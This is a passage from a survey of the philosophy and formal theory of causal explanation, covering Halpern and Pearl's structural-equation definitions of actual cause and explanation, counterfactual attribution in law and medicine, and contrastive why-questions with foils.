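American states that sued tobacco companies for hiding the dangers of smoking faced the same problem when they sought compensation for the cost of treating smokers. The companies could reply that smokers die early and so cost the health services less. Courts usually refused to hear this argument and, as a matter of policy, compared the actual world with one in which people lived just as long but were healthier. Dawid and Musio conclude that what we keep the same in the imagined world is "a matter of imagination rather than science". This seems right about the choice of comparison, but once a court has made that choice, what would have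 happened is a factual question.

The "but for" test doesn't work in every case. If Juanita had taken two drugs, each of which would have given her diabetes on its own, neither would pass the test, although at least one presumably caused her illness. Such cases require a more careful definition of an actual cause.

### Whether decisions need counterfactuals

Dawid and Musio think that attribution requires counterfactuals but decisions do not. Juanita can decide from her two forecasts without knowing how many women would develop diabetes only if they took the drug, a number that no data could reveal. Dawid and Musio admit that a structural-equation model can reproduce any such pair of forecasts, but say that we gain nothing by using one.

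Dawid and Musio also warn that the extra machinery leads people to ask questions that may have no meaning. When patients in a trial do not always take what the doctors assign them, economists often estimate the effect on "compliers", who would take the drug if assigned to it but not otherwise. But we usually cannot tell who the compliers are, and someone who complies on one occasion might not on another. Dawid and Musio therefore doubt that the estimate has much practical use.

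Pearl uses a single framework for all three levels, so the same equations answer questions about both decisions and single cases. He and Scott Mueller have argued that doctors should consider counterfactuals too, because it matters how many patients a treatment would help and how many it would harm, not just the difference between the two numbers. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn reply that a doctor should treat whenever the average effect is positive, and so should make the same decision for populations A and B. Mueller and Pearl could object that in population B the drug harms 30% of patients.

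If Karl only wants to recover, Dawid and Senn are right. His chances are 70% with the drug and 60% without it in either population, and he can't find out which type of patient he is. If he learned something more about himself, say that he is severely ill, he should use the forecasts for patients like that, but those are still only forecasts. The counterfactuals matter to someone who thinks making a patient ill is worse than failing to cure one, so the disagreement is partly about ethics.

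Watson and Beckers consider a rule that a doctor should treat only if the drug helps more than three times as many patients as it harms. In Karl's trial, the drug would meet this condition only if it harmed fewer than 5% of patients. The trial results are compatible with any figure from 0% to 30%, so they can't show whether it does. Dawid and Senn complain that such rules are mostly uninformative for this reason.

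Watson and Beckers answer with a trial in which 49% recover with treatment and 21% without it. Under the rule, the doctor should then treat if the drug harms fewer than 14% of patients. The trial alone shows only that it harms at most 21%, and adding data on patients who chose for themselves whether to take it lowers this maximum to 16%. If we also assume that the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of recovery, the maximum falls to 11.5%, so the doctor should treat.

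So we can sometimes apply the rule without knowing exactly how many patients the drug harms. But when outcomes depend on chance, "harm" has an odd meaning. Suppose a drug leaves every patient's chance of recovery unchanged at 50%. On Watson and Beckers's account, a quarter of patients would have recovered only without the drug, and so count as harmed, while another quarter count as helped. They suggest that doctors allow for this when deciding how much weight to give to harm. It could also be a reason to look only at the chances, as Dawid and Senn do.

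### Forward and reverse questions

Gelman similarly distinguishes forward from reverse causal questions. Forward questions are about what would happen if we did something, such as how schooling affects knowledge. Reverse questions are about what causes something we have noticed, such as why more attractive people earn more money.

Gelman identifies reverse questions with what Mill called the causes of effects, but some of his examples concern a single event and others a pattern in a population. He asks, for instance, whether North Vietnam won the war because of the Tet Offensive, American public opinion, the country's terrain or the skill of its generals. He thinks that merely asking such a question about a single event shows that nobody can answer it. The question about attractive people concerns a population, and he considers such questions difficult but not meaningless. Dawid, Humphreys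 and Musio point out that when Gelman and the economist Guido Imbens wrote about reverse questions in 2013, they meant the search for causes that have an effect on an outcome. This is still a question about the effects of causes, unlike the question of whether the medicine cured Ann.

Gelman suggests that we can answer a reverse question about a pattern by adding factors until the difference we noticed disappears. For example, if attractive people earned more only because they were more confident, the difference in pay would disappear when we compared equally confident people. We would then have to ask forward questions to check that confidence does raise pay. Gelman thinks reverse questions motivate much, and perhaps most, social science research, although researchers can usually answer only forward ones.

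## How a cause becomes an explanation for someone who does not know it

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so if Suzy had not thrown, his rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore fails the "but for" test, yet most people would say it caused the bottle to shatter. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause acts before another can.

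The example comes from David Lewis. Any theory that explains events by their actual causes has to deal with it, including Halpern and Pearl's. They first define what it means for one event to cause another, then use what the asker knows to work out which causes would explain the event to her.

### Holding the facts fixed

Someone who blames Suzy will point out that her rock hit the bottle and Billy's did not. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, turned this observation into a definition. His structural-equation model has a variable for each throw (ST and BT), one for each rock's hitting the bottle (SH and BH), and one for the bottle's shattering (BS). Each is 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it does not:

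SH = ST

BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0; otherwise BH = 0

BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1; otherwise BS = 0.

In the actual context both children throw, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

We write (M, u) ⊨ φ if φ is true in model M and context u, and (M, u) ⊨ [do(X = x)] φ if φ would be true after an intervention that set X to x. X can be one variable or several. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

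- AC1. (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The cause and the effect both happened.
- AC2. There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and a different setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [do(X = x′, W = w)] ¬φ. If X had been different and W had stayed as it actually was, the effect would not have happened.
- AC3. No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, Suzy's throwing and sneezing would be a cause too.

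If W is empty, AC2 is the "but for" test. For Suzy, we let W be BH and hold it at its actual value of 0. If she had not thrown and Billy's rock had still not hit the bottle, the bottle would be whole, so her throw is a cause. We can't do the same for Billy because Suzy's rock did hit the bottle, and no actual facts we could hold fixed would make the shattering depend on his throw.

Holding BH at 0 means imagining that Billy throws straight, nothing gets in the way, and his rock still does not hit. Halpern and Pass admit that fixing variables like this looks ad hoc at first, but reply that it lets us isolate one route from a cause to an effect. For example, to find out whether a drug helps patients in some way other than by lowering their blood pressure, we have to imagine them taking the drug without their blood pressure changing, however odd that may be physically.

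Two earlier versions of the definition, from 2001 and 2005, allowed us to give other variables values they did not actually have. We could then show that Suzy's throw was a cause by imagining that Billy had not thrown. But the same method would make Billy's throw a cause too, so those versions needed a further condition to exclude it, and that condition was hard to get right. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, but B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots his own. The 2001 version still counts A's loading of B's gun as a cause of the death.

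When either of two things would be enough to produce an effect, neither meets AC2 alone. If Juanita took two drugs that would each have given her diabetes, the actual cause is the pair, and each drug is only part of a cause. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) applies the definition to the pixels of an image and follows Halpern's convention of treating part of a cause as a cause.

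This convention gives a reasonable result for the drugs but a more debatable one in an example of Christopher Hitchcock's. An assassin decides at the last moment not to poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee, and the man drinks it and survives. He would have died only if there had been poison and no antidote, so the antidote counts as part of a cause of his survival, even though there was no poison to neutralise. Halpern finds this "not so unreasonable" but accepts that others may disagree. He can avoid the result by ignoring situations that are less normal than the actual one.

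### What the asker considers possible

Halpern and Pearl represent the asker's epistemic state by a set K of contexts, namely those she considers possible. The current version of their definition comes from Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*, and Halpern (2024), in *Mathematical Explanations*, restates it. X = x is an explanation of φ relative to K if:

- EX1(a). In every context in K where X = x and φ are both true, some part of X = x is a cause of φ or part of a cause.
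- EX1(b). (M, u) ⊨ [do(X = x)] φ for every context u in K.
- EX2. No smaller part of X = x meets both EX1(a) and EX1(b).
- EX3. X = x and φ are both true in at least one context in K.

The explanation is nontrivial if it also meets a further condition:

- EX4. In some context in K, φ is true and X = x is not.

Halpern regards EX1(b) as the key clause. It requires an explanation to be enough to bring about φ in every situation that the asker considers possible. EX1(a) excludes things that would have been enough to bring about φ but did not actually cause it. It requires only one part of the explanation to be a cause, since we may have to add the other parts to meet EX1(b). EX2 excludes anything superfluous, and EX3 excludes answers that the asker already knows to be false. EX4 excludes answers that she could have worked out just from learning that φ is true.

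Suppose two arsonists may each have dropped a match in a dry forest. The asker knows how many matches it takes to burn the forest down, but not who dropped one. Before she hears about the fire, she considers four contexts possible:

| Who dropped a match | One match is enough | It takes both matches |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No fire | No fire |
| Only the first arsonist | Fire, caused by the first | No fire |
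| Only the second arsonist | Fire, caused by the second | No fire |
| Both | Fire, caused by the two together | Fire, with each arsonist a cause |

If one match is enough to start the fire, "the first arsonist dropped a match" explains it. His match is a cause, or part of one, in every context where he dropped it and there was a fire, and dropping it would start a fire in all four contexts. The asker also doesn't already know that he dropped it, since the second arsonist might have acted alone. "The second arsonist dropped a match" is an equally good explanation, but an explanation that cited both matches would violate EX2.

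If it takes both matches to start the fire, each arsonist is a cause, because there would have been no fire without him. But the first arsonist alone does not explain the fire. In the context where neither dropped a match, making him drop one would not burn the forest down, so his match fails EX1(b). Only the two together explain the fire. Halpern and Pearl's intuition is that someone who heard about one arsonist would immediately want to know who the accomplice was.

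What explains an event can therefore differ from what caused it. When both men dropped matches and one was enough to start the fire, either match alone explains the fire, even though neither alone was the cause. When the fire needed both matches, each was a cause, but an explanation has to mention both.

The answer also changes with what the asker knows. Suppose it takes both matches to start the fire, and the police already know that the first arsonist dropped his. They consider only two contexts possible, one in which the second arsonist dropped a match and one in which he did not. "The second arsonist dropped a match" is now a complete explanation, and mentioning the first arsonist is unnecessary.

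The definition gives a stranger result in a version of the rock-throwing story that Halpern and Pass discuss. The asker considers three contexts possible: both children threw and Suzy's rock arrived first, both threw and Billy's arrived first, or only Suzy threw. Under the definition, the explanation of the broken bottle is that both threw. Neither throw is enough by itself, because neither was a cause if the other child's rock arrived first. But the asker already knew that Suzy threw, so she learns only that Billy threw too, which makes her less confident that Suzy broke the bottle. If naming one arsonist is a worse explanation because the asker still has to ask about an accomplice, this answer should be faulted too, because she still has to ask whose rock broke the bottle.

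### Whether an explanation has to be news

In the 2005 version, EX4 applied to every explanation, not just nontrivial ones, so an explanation had to be something the asker did not already know. K contained only contexts in which φ was true, because Halpern and Pearl assumed that someone who asks why there was a fire knows that there was one. They required the explanation to be a sufficient cause of φ (an actual cause, possibly with superfluous additions) in every context in K where the explanation was true. The current version replaces this requirement with EX1(a) and EX1(b).

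These changes matter when starting the fire takes both matches and nothing else could have started it. Once the asker sees the fire, she knows that both men dropped matches, so K shrinks to one context. Under the 2005 version, the fire then has no explanation, and Halpern and Pearl say that she doesn't need one. Under the current version, the two matches still explain the fire, but trivially.

Both versions count the two matches as informative if something else might have burnt the forest. Suppose the asker knows about the fire and considers three contexts possible: lightning struck and only the first arsonist dropped a match, lightning struck and only the second did, or both did and there was no lightning. The two matches together are an explanation, but neither is one alone, because a single match may have made no difference. The explanation is informative because the asker could not have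 known just from seeing the fire that both matches were dropped.

One objection to the 2005 version is that people often say "that explains it" after learning a fact, when they already know it. Halpern and Pearl answer that the fact explains the event relative to what the person knew before. This answer works well for someone who has just learned the fact, but less well for the specialist who has known for years why Johansson is ill. It would be odd to say that his illness has no explanation for her, when she could explain it better than anyone. Under the current version, she can have an explanation even if telling it to her would be pointless.

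That is a step towards Skow's view that the listener affects only whether an answer is worth giving. But the asker's knowledge still affects EX1(b), as the examples of the police and the two matches show.

An asker may also be unsure what causes what. To allow for this, Halpern and Pearl put pairs of a model and a context into K, and let an explanation combine causal information with facts. Someone who knows that only syphilis leads to paresis learns nothing from hearing that a patient with paresis had syphilis, but someone who does not know this can learn both the causal connection and the fact that the patient had syphilis.

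Halpern and Pearl's fourth clause still requires the facts to be new to the person asking, regardless of the causal information. Johansson's friend knew about his job but not about asbestos, so she needed only the causal information. Read literally, the clause excludes the answer that helped her, although Halpern and Pearl introduced their theory with this example. It would be better to require that either the facts or the causal information be new to the person.

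### Partial explanations and explanatory power

Suppose Victoria has a tan. A trip to the Canary Islands would have given her one if it was sunny there, and so would a visit to a tanning salon. The complete explanation is that she went to the Canary Islands and it was sunny. "She went to the Canary Islands" seems perfectly good by itself, but it doesn't meet the definition because the asker considers it possible that Victoria went, found no sun, and got her tan at a salon, in which case the trip did not cause it.

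Halpern and Pearl call the trip a partial explanation. Its goodness is the probability that it caused the tan, given that Victoria went and is tanned:

goodness = P(X = x caused φ | X = x and φ).

If the asker is 90% sure that it was sunny, given that Victoria went and came back with a tan, the goodness is 0.9. A complete explanation has a goodness of 1. The current version has two probabilities, one for EX1(a) and one for EX1(b). For Victoria, the first is again 0.9. The second is the probability that she would have a tan if somebody had sent her to the Canary Islands, whether or not she actually went.

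Alice's answer that she had been in Rome was also partial in this sense, but Bob inferred that it had been sunny. Halpern and Pearl's definition covers only the facts that the answer states, so it leaves out such inferences. These inferences may be why a partial explanation so often satisfies people completely.

An explanation can have high goodness and still be of little use. Suppose someone asks why a forest burnt down and is told there was oxygen in the air. If she never doubted that, the answer fails EX4. If she thinks there is a tiny chance that some other gas fed the fire, the answer may tell her something new. Its goodness is then close to 1, because the fire would hardly ever have burnt without oxygen, but she still learns almost nothing about why there was a fire.

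To deal with this, Halpern and Pearl define the explanatory power of X = x by going back to the asker's probabilities before she learned about the fire, which we can write as P⁻:

power = P⁻(X = x causes φ | X = x).

Suppose she thought the forest had a one in a thousand chance of burning that day. Given that there was oxygen, the chance was still about one in a thousand, so the oxygen has very little explanatory power. Given that an arsonist dropped a match, the chance might have been one in two.

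Gärdenfors had proposed a simpler measure of explanatory power, the probability of φ given X = x. A falling barometer has great power to explain rain by his measure, since rain usually follows, but none by Halpern and Pearl's, because the barometer never causes the rain.

More powerful explanations are usually more detailed, and so less likely to be true. For example, "Victoria went to the Canary Islands and it was sunny there" is a more powerful explanation than "Victoria went to the Canary Islands", but it can't be more probable. Halpern and Pearl admit they have no rule for weighing power, goodness and probability against each other, so someone choosing between two explanations may get no answer from their theory.

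### The April rain

An example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett shows how much depends on exactly what is being explained. It rains heavily in April, there are electrical storms in May and June, and in June lightning sets a forest on fire. Without the rain, the forest would have caught fire in May. It seems absurd to say that the rain caused the fire, but by the "but for" test it caused the June fire.

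Halpern and Pearl accept both judgments. The rain is a cause of there being a fire in June, since without it the fire would have happened in May. It is not a cause of there being a fire at all, because the storms would have started one in May or June anyway. So if someone knows there was a storm, but not when, and asks why there was a fire, the rain is not part of the answer.

If she asks instead why there was a fire in June, she might consider three contexts possible: rain with storms in both months, rain with a storm only in June, or no rain with a storm only in June. Under the 2005 version, the rain explains the June fire. This is doubtful, because if the only storm was in June, the forest would have burnt in June with or without the rain.

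The current version gives a different result, but that result depends on how we describe the storms. Halpern and Pearl use one variable for the storms in both months, with four possible values. If there was rain and a storm only in June, the storms alone are a cause of the June fire, since there would have been no fire without any storms. AC3 therefore prevents us from adding the rain to this cause, and the rain is only a partial explanation.

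Now suppose we describe the same weather with two storm variables, one for May and one for June. The rain and the absence of a May storm are together a cause of the June fire, because the forest would have burnt in May if there had been no rain and a May storm, and neither change alone would have been enough. The rain is therefore part of a cause again, and the explanation is complete.

### Who chooses the variables?

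The answer in Suzy's case also depends on which variables the model includes. If it includes only the two throws and the broken bottle, the throws have the same role and are jointly the cause. Adding variables for which rock hit the bottle gives the right answer, that Suzy's throw was the cause. We have a reason to add them apart from wanting that answer, because anyone who watched could see whose rock hit.

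The choice is harder to defend in other cases. Suppose both arsonists drop matches, and either match is enough to burn the forest. The second arsonist's lawyer proposes a model with an extra variable, which is 1 only if the second man dropped a match and the first did not. The forest burns if the first man dropped a match or this variable is 1. This model predicts a fire in the same cases as the model without the extra variable. But the extra variable is actually 0, and if we hold it at 0, there would have been no fire without the first man's match. In this model, the first man is the sole cause, and the second is not even part of a cause.

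Halpern discusses the same model with lightning in place of one arsonist, and considers the result a feature of his definition. He argues that the variables we choose show what we care about, which here is only whether the lightning caused the fire. That may be true of someone who asks out of curiosity. But a court cannot let the defendant's lawyer decide what to care about, and the definition gives no reason to prefer the original model.

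In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) responds to supposed counterexamples by arguing that many of them fit two different stories, which can be told apart by adding variables. In one example, a lamp has three switches that can each point left, right or to the middle. The lamp is on when the first switch points right and the other two point left. If the rule is that the lamp comes on whenever at least two switches agree, the first switch seems irrelevant. If the rule is that it comes on whenever at least one position has no switch pointing to it, the first switch seems to matter, because it is not pointing to the middle. With three switches, the two rules always give the same result. This supports Halpern's claim that equations for the switches and the lamp can leave out something relevant to our judgments. But someone who doesn't know how the lamp works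 will not know which variables to add.

Adding a variable can even create an explanation. Suppose a television has sound but no picture. The owner knows that a faulty picture tube would cause this, and that the picture sometimes disappears for no reason anyone understands. If she thinks both may have happened at once, the faulty tube is only a partial explanation, and when the tube works, nothing in her model explains the missing picture.

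If the owner names the unknown factor and adds it to the model as a variable, that factor can then explain why there is no picture. Halpern and Pearl point out that people often do this, by introducing gods to account for mysterious events or by naming a cluster of symptoms so that the name can serve as an explanation. As with the soporific virtue of opium, the owner does learn something, that the tube may not be to blame, but she could have learned this without the name. An answer can therefore meet the definition by ruling out possibilities, even if the asker understands the cause no better than before.

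### Competing definitions

Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of actual cause is the right one. He thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. He had already concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that there must be more to causality than structural equations.

The definitions give different results in some practical cases. Suppose company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60, and it takes 80 to kill the fish. By the modified definition, only A is a cause, since the fish would have died without B's pollutant. By the two earlier versions, B is also a cause if A could have dumped an amount such as 50 kilograms, but not if A could only have dumped 100 or nothing. It seems wrong for B's responsibility to depend on what A might have done. But Halpern notes that B would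 typically count as a contributing cause in law, which the modified definition does not allow. He suggests measuring degrees of blame separately.

Rival definitions have their own problems. Hitchcock proposed in 2001 that we look at one path from cause to effect and hold everything off the path fixed. Suppose a spark lights two fuses, either of which would set off a bomb. If we follow the first fuse and hold the second one lit, the bomb goes off even without the spark, and the same happens if we follow the second. So the spark is not a cause by Hitchcock's definition, but it is by Halpern's, because there would have been no explosion without it (the "but for" test).

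There are also competing definitions of explanation. McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, suggest that Halpern changed the original definition because it gave counterintuitive results in many standard examples. They report that Borner found that Halpern's version can also give counterintuitive results, and proposed a third. The disagreement does limited damage because one can replace the definition of cause inside Halpern and Pearl's theory and keep the rest, including the idea that an explanation supplies a cause the asker did not know about.

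### Beyond causal models

In structural-equation models, only a combination of particular facts can be a cause. Halpern and Pearl therefore exclude explanations such as "one arsonist or the other did it", though a detective might well give one. They suggest adding a variable for whether there was an arsonist at all.

Halpern and Pass remove this restriction by stating the definition without structural equations. Roughly, A is a cause of B if both are true and, for some true statement C, B would have been false if A had been false and C still true. For Suzy, C is the statement that Billy's rock did not hit. AC3 has a counterpart that excludes superfluous additions. We can use this definition wherever we can say which counterfactuals are true, including in Lewis's theory, where we consider the possible worlds most similar to ours. A and B can then describe somebody's beliefs or contain "or".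 The definition of explanation carries over too, with K as a set of possible worlds. Halpern and Pass prove that in structural-equation models both definitions agree with the old ones, provided we choose C from the right set of statements.

The new definition also allows a counterfactual to change the past. Suppose that if Billy had not thrown, it would have been because neither child felt like throwing. Then the bottle would not have shattered, so Billy's throw counts as a cause of its shattering. To avoid this result, we can include in C the background facts that led both children to throw.

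The results depend heavily on which statements we allow as C. If we allow any statement containing "or", everything true becomes a cause of everything else that is true. If we allow only combinations of particular facts, the answer sometimes differs from the old definition's. Suppose Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a 100-digit code. He runs away, and it explodes. The old definition counts his running away as a cause, because some code would have saved the building. The restricted definition, more sensibly, counts it as a cause only if he would have entered the right code, which is unlikely unless he knew it. But if the code had only one digit and Bob could have tried every digit, the old definition seems better. Halpern and Pass are still looking for a set of statements that gives the right answer in both cases.

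Halpern has also tried to apply the theory to mathematics. One explanation of why 4373 is the sum of two squares is that it is a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and by Fermat's two-squares theorem every such prime is the sum of two squares. But mathematical truths hold in every possible context, so by the usual definition the asker already knows them all. Halpern therefore includes impossible contexts in K, such as one in which 4373 is not prime. This describes the asker's ignorance well, but EX1(a) relies on interventions, and it is less clear what it would mean to intervene on a number so that it stops being prime.

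### The cost of finding actual causes

To check whether something was a cause, we may have to try holding many different sets of variables fixed. With 30 other variables, there are more than a billion sets. Halpern proved that deciding whether the value of a single variable was a cause is NP-complete. This means we can check a proposed set quickly, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a set that passes the check in every case.

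The earlier versions are probably harder still. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2002), in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, report that, under standard assumptions about computation, finding explanations is in general harder than finding causes. They also found fast methods for some special cases, such as models in which the arrows form a tree leading to the effect and each variable has few possible values and depends directly on only a few others.

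Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, point out that existing exact methods handle only variables with two values and require complete knowledge of the equations. Their method starts with small changes to the facts and extends only the most promising ones, so it can miss some causes. It needs only a way to predict the result of a given change, such as a simulator, and a rough measure of how close each change comes to preventing the effect. In their tests it found approximately the right set of causes, even when variables had more than two values or outcomes depended partly on chance.

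In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) draw sets of variables at random and average how much the suspected cause matters across them, instead of searching for one set that makes it matter. The result is a score rather than a yes or no.

Urbaniak and colleagues can also distinguish cases that Halpern's definition treats alike. Suppose a man drops a lit match beside a petrol pump and starts a fire. In another version, he drops it far away, but it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the pump. Halpern's definition counts the match as a cause in both versions. Urbaniak and colleagues can give it a lower score in the second by making freak circumstances less likely to enter the average. The user has to choose how likely those circumstances are to enter, and random sampling may miss the one set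 of variables that would have revealed a cause. In the worst case, finding that set by sampling takes as long as trying every set.

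## How the contrast in a question selects among causes

When asked why he robbed banks, the American bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly answered, "because that's where the money is". (Sutton later wrote that a reporter had made this up.) Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, use the story to show that an answer can be true without answering the question that was asked. The asker wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than robbing nobody, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

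The alternative that an asker has in mind is called the foil. The money in the banks and whatever turned Sutton to crime were both causes of his robbing banks, so we can't tell from the causes alone which to mention. Halpern and Pearl's definition does not help either, because it defines what explains the statement "Sutton robs banks", which is the same whichever foil the asker has in mind.

### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

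Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, made foils part of a general theory. He holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that three things determine which question someone is asking:

- The topic is the fact the question is about.
- The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic.
- The relevance relation determines what sort of thing counts as an answer.

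Suppose the topic is that Adam ate the apple. If we want to know why he ate it rather than a pear, the answer may be that Eve offered him an apple. If we want to know why he ate it rather than refusing it, we are probably asking about his motives. The relevance relation matters when someone asks why blood circulates, because "Because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" are different sorts of answer. Aristotle would have called the first an efficient cause and the second a final cause.

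On this theory, a why-question presupposes that the topic is true and everything else in the contrast class is false. We can't ask why Peter rather than Paul has paresis if they both have it. A good answer favours the topic over the alternatives, and it can do so while making the topic less probable. In one of van Fraassen's examples, ten of many possible outcomes start with a probability of 9.9% each. The answer lowers the actual outcome to 9% but leaves each of the others below 0.1%, so the actual outcome is now far more probable than any of them.

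Van Fraassen also applied his theory to the problem of the flagpole and its shadow. In a story he tells, a guest at a French country house complains that the shadow of a tower spoils the terrace at teatime. The host says he built the tower in 1930 and made it 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 that year. A maid says instead that he had killed a servant he loved, and that he made the tower tall enough for its shadow to cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. If she is right, the length of the shadow seems to explain the height of the tower.

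But the host wanted a long shadow before there was any shadow, and this wish made him build so high. The shadow is part of the answer as his goal, just as health is when we explain why a man walks after dinner. The story therefore does not show that an effect can explain its own cause.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no limits on the relevance relation. Their main example, described by Lloyd and Anderson (1993) in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, is the question of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day of that year. The relevance relation is the influence of the stars, so a true description of where the stars and planets were would answer the question. If we can choose any relation, almost any fact can explain almost any other.

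Lloyd and Anderson reply that van Fraassen did set a limit. He wrote that a factor can be relevant to an explanation only if it is relevant according to accepted science, and that the context then selects from those factors. Since astrology is not accepted science, he too would reject the question about Kennedy. Kitcher and Salmon had expected this kind of answer, and argued that if van Fraassen limits the relevance relation, he has to admit that a theory can have an objective merit besides fitting what we observe, which he denies. Lloyd and Anderson respond that we can find out which relations are objective only by consulting our best theories.

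This seems to be an adequate defence of van Fraassen's theory as an account of which questions scientists should answer. But it gives context a much smaller role. We know from science that a bullet can cause a death and a planet's position cannot, and the asker's interests only select among the possible causes. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) criticises the stronger view that the truth of an explanation depends on what the context counts as relevant.

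### What made the difference

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré give an example in which an Indian peasant says that a drought caused a famine, while an official of the World Health Organization says that the government caused it by failing to build up food reserves. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, suggests that the peasant and the official have different foils. The drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why the famine is in India rather than in other countries.

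Lipton's difference condition says that to explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q did not happen. Suppose Smith has paresis and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis if Jones did not have syphilis, but not if Jones had it too.

A contrastive answer can therefore need fewer causes than a full one. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis, because Jones did not have syphilis and could not have developed paresis without it. We don't need to know what else had to happen in Smith's brain. We can also leave out everything the two men had in common, even if it was necessary for Smith's illness.

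Specifying the contrast also helps with the dispute between Scriven and Hempel about whether syphilis explains paresis. According to Sober, a hypothesis cannot explain why one thing happened rather than another if it makes the first no more probable than the second. Most people with syphilis never get paresis, so by this standard Smith's syphilis does not explain why he has paresis rather than being free of it. But it did make him more likely to get paresis than Jones, who did not have syphilis, so it may explain why Smith rather than Jones has paresis. Hempel may have been right about the first question and Scriven about the second.

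Contrastive questions can be harder to answer than plain ones. David Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 partly because he had good friends there. That is a reasonable answer to why he went to Monash, but not to why he went there rather than to Oxford, where he also had good friends. The invitation from Monash answers the second question, provided Oxford did not invite him.

Lewis proposed that we explain why P rather than Q happened by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. Lipton objects that this rule allows causes that don't explain the contrast. If both universities had invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would pass the test because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, but it would not explain why he chose Monash. Another proposal is to explain P and add that P ruled out Q. This fails for Smith and Jones, because Smith's illness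 did not prevent Jones from getting ill.

The difference condition resembles a method that John Stuart Mill recommended for finding causes. We compare a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't, and look for the one relevant difference. If Smith has paresis and Jones doesn't, and their medical histories differ only in that Smith had syphilis, we can infer that syphilis is a cause of paresis. We can therefore use the same comparison in causal inference, to discover the cause, and in contrastive explanation, to decide whether to mention a cause we already know. In both, the difficulty is that two real cases usually differ in many ways, and Lipton admits that he has no rule for this.

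He also leaves open what counts as a counterpart. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that does not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. And when the mercury in a thermometer rises rather than falls because the temperature rose, there is no second thermometer to compare it with.

### Foils in structural-equation models

Miller adapted Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause to contrastive questions. Roughly, the answer to "why P rather than Q?" consists of two sets of values for the same variables: the actual values, which are at least part of a cause of P, and different values that would have been at least part of a cause of Q, perhaps after some further changes.

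In an example from Miller's survey, a program labels pictures of small creatures by features such as these (the table simplifies the zoology):

| | Legs | Eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Fly | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Suppose the program labels a picture "beetle", and would not have done so if the number of legs, eyes or wings had been different. A full explanation of the label then mentions all three. If someone asks why it said "beetle" rather than "fly", it is enough to say that the creature has two eyes rather than five. If the foil is "spider", all three features differ, and changing the number of legs alone would not have produced that label. Miller's definition therefore allows other features to change as well, though the explainer may still choose to mention only the legs.

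This gives Lipton's "counterpart" a definite meaning in many cases, because the counterpart of an event is another value of the same variable. A fall in temperature is the counterpart of a rise, so we don't need a second thermometer for comparison. Miller separately treats questions that compare two actual cases, such as those of Smith and Jones. His definition still leaves open who chooses the variables, and McAreavey and Liu have proposed changes to the definition.

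### Questions without a foil

It is unclear whether every why-question has a foil. The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber distinguish three kinds of contrast. We can ask why a thing has one property rather than another, why it has a property that something else lacks, or why it has a property now that it lacked before. They also recognise plain questions, which have no foil. According to Miller's survey, they think people usually ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens, and plain ones out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. Answering a plain question requires an unbroken chain of causes leading to the fact.

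Any question "why P?" can be given a foil by reading it as "why P rather than not P?", but this does little to narrow down the answer because, as Lipton points out, "not P" is very vague. The sprinter Johnson might have failed to win a race because he trained less, fell over or stayed at home. If we ask why he won rather than his rival Christie, we can compare the two and look for something that only Johnson did, such as taking steroids. Van Bouwel and Weber seem right, though, that someone who asks how a river formed may have no more definite foil in mind.

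### Working out the foil

People seldom state their foils, so whoever answers has to guess them. Besch and Gerstenberg tested how people do this. Their 200 American participants read 15 short stories, three versions each of five situations. In one, Sally opens a window. A group of 51 chose which of three foils someone asking "Why did Sally open the window?" had in mind, such as Sally turning on the air conditioning instead.

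The other participants never saw the why-question. One group read the stories without learning what Sally did, and chose what could happen next. Another group knew what she did and chose the alternative closest to it. The last group also knew, and chose what could have happened instead. Besch and Gerstenberg then compared how often each group chose each of the 45 options:

| Question put to the other group | Correlation with choice of foil |
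|---|---|
| What could have happened instead? | 0.82 |
| What is closest to what happened? | 0.62 |
| What could happen next? | 0.58 |

People's expectations can change once they know what happened. In one version of the story, Frank wants cooler air, and opening the window would not help much. At first, we might expect Frank to do something. Once we learn that Sally opened the window, we may suppose that she wanted to cool the room too, and wonder why she didn't use the air conditioning.

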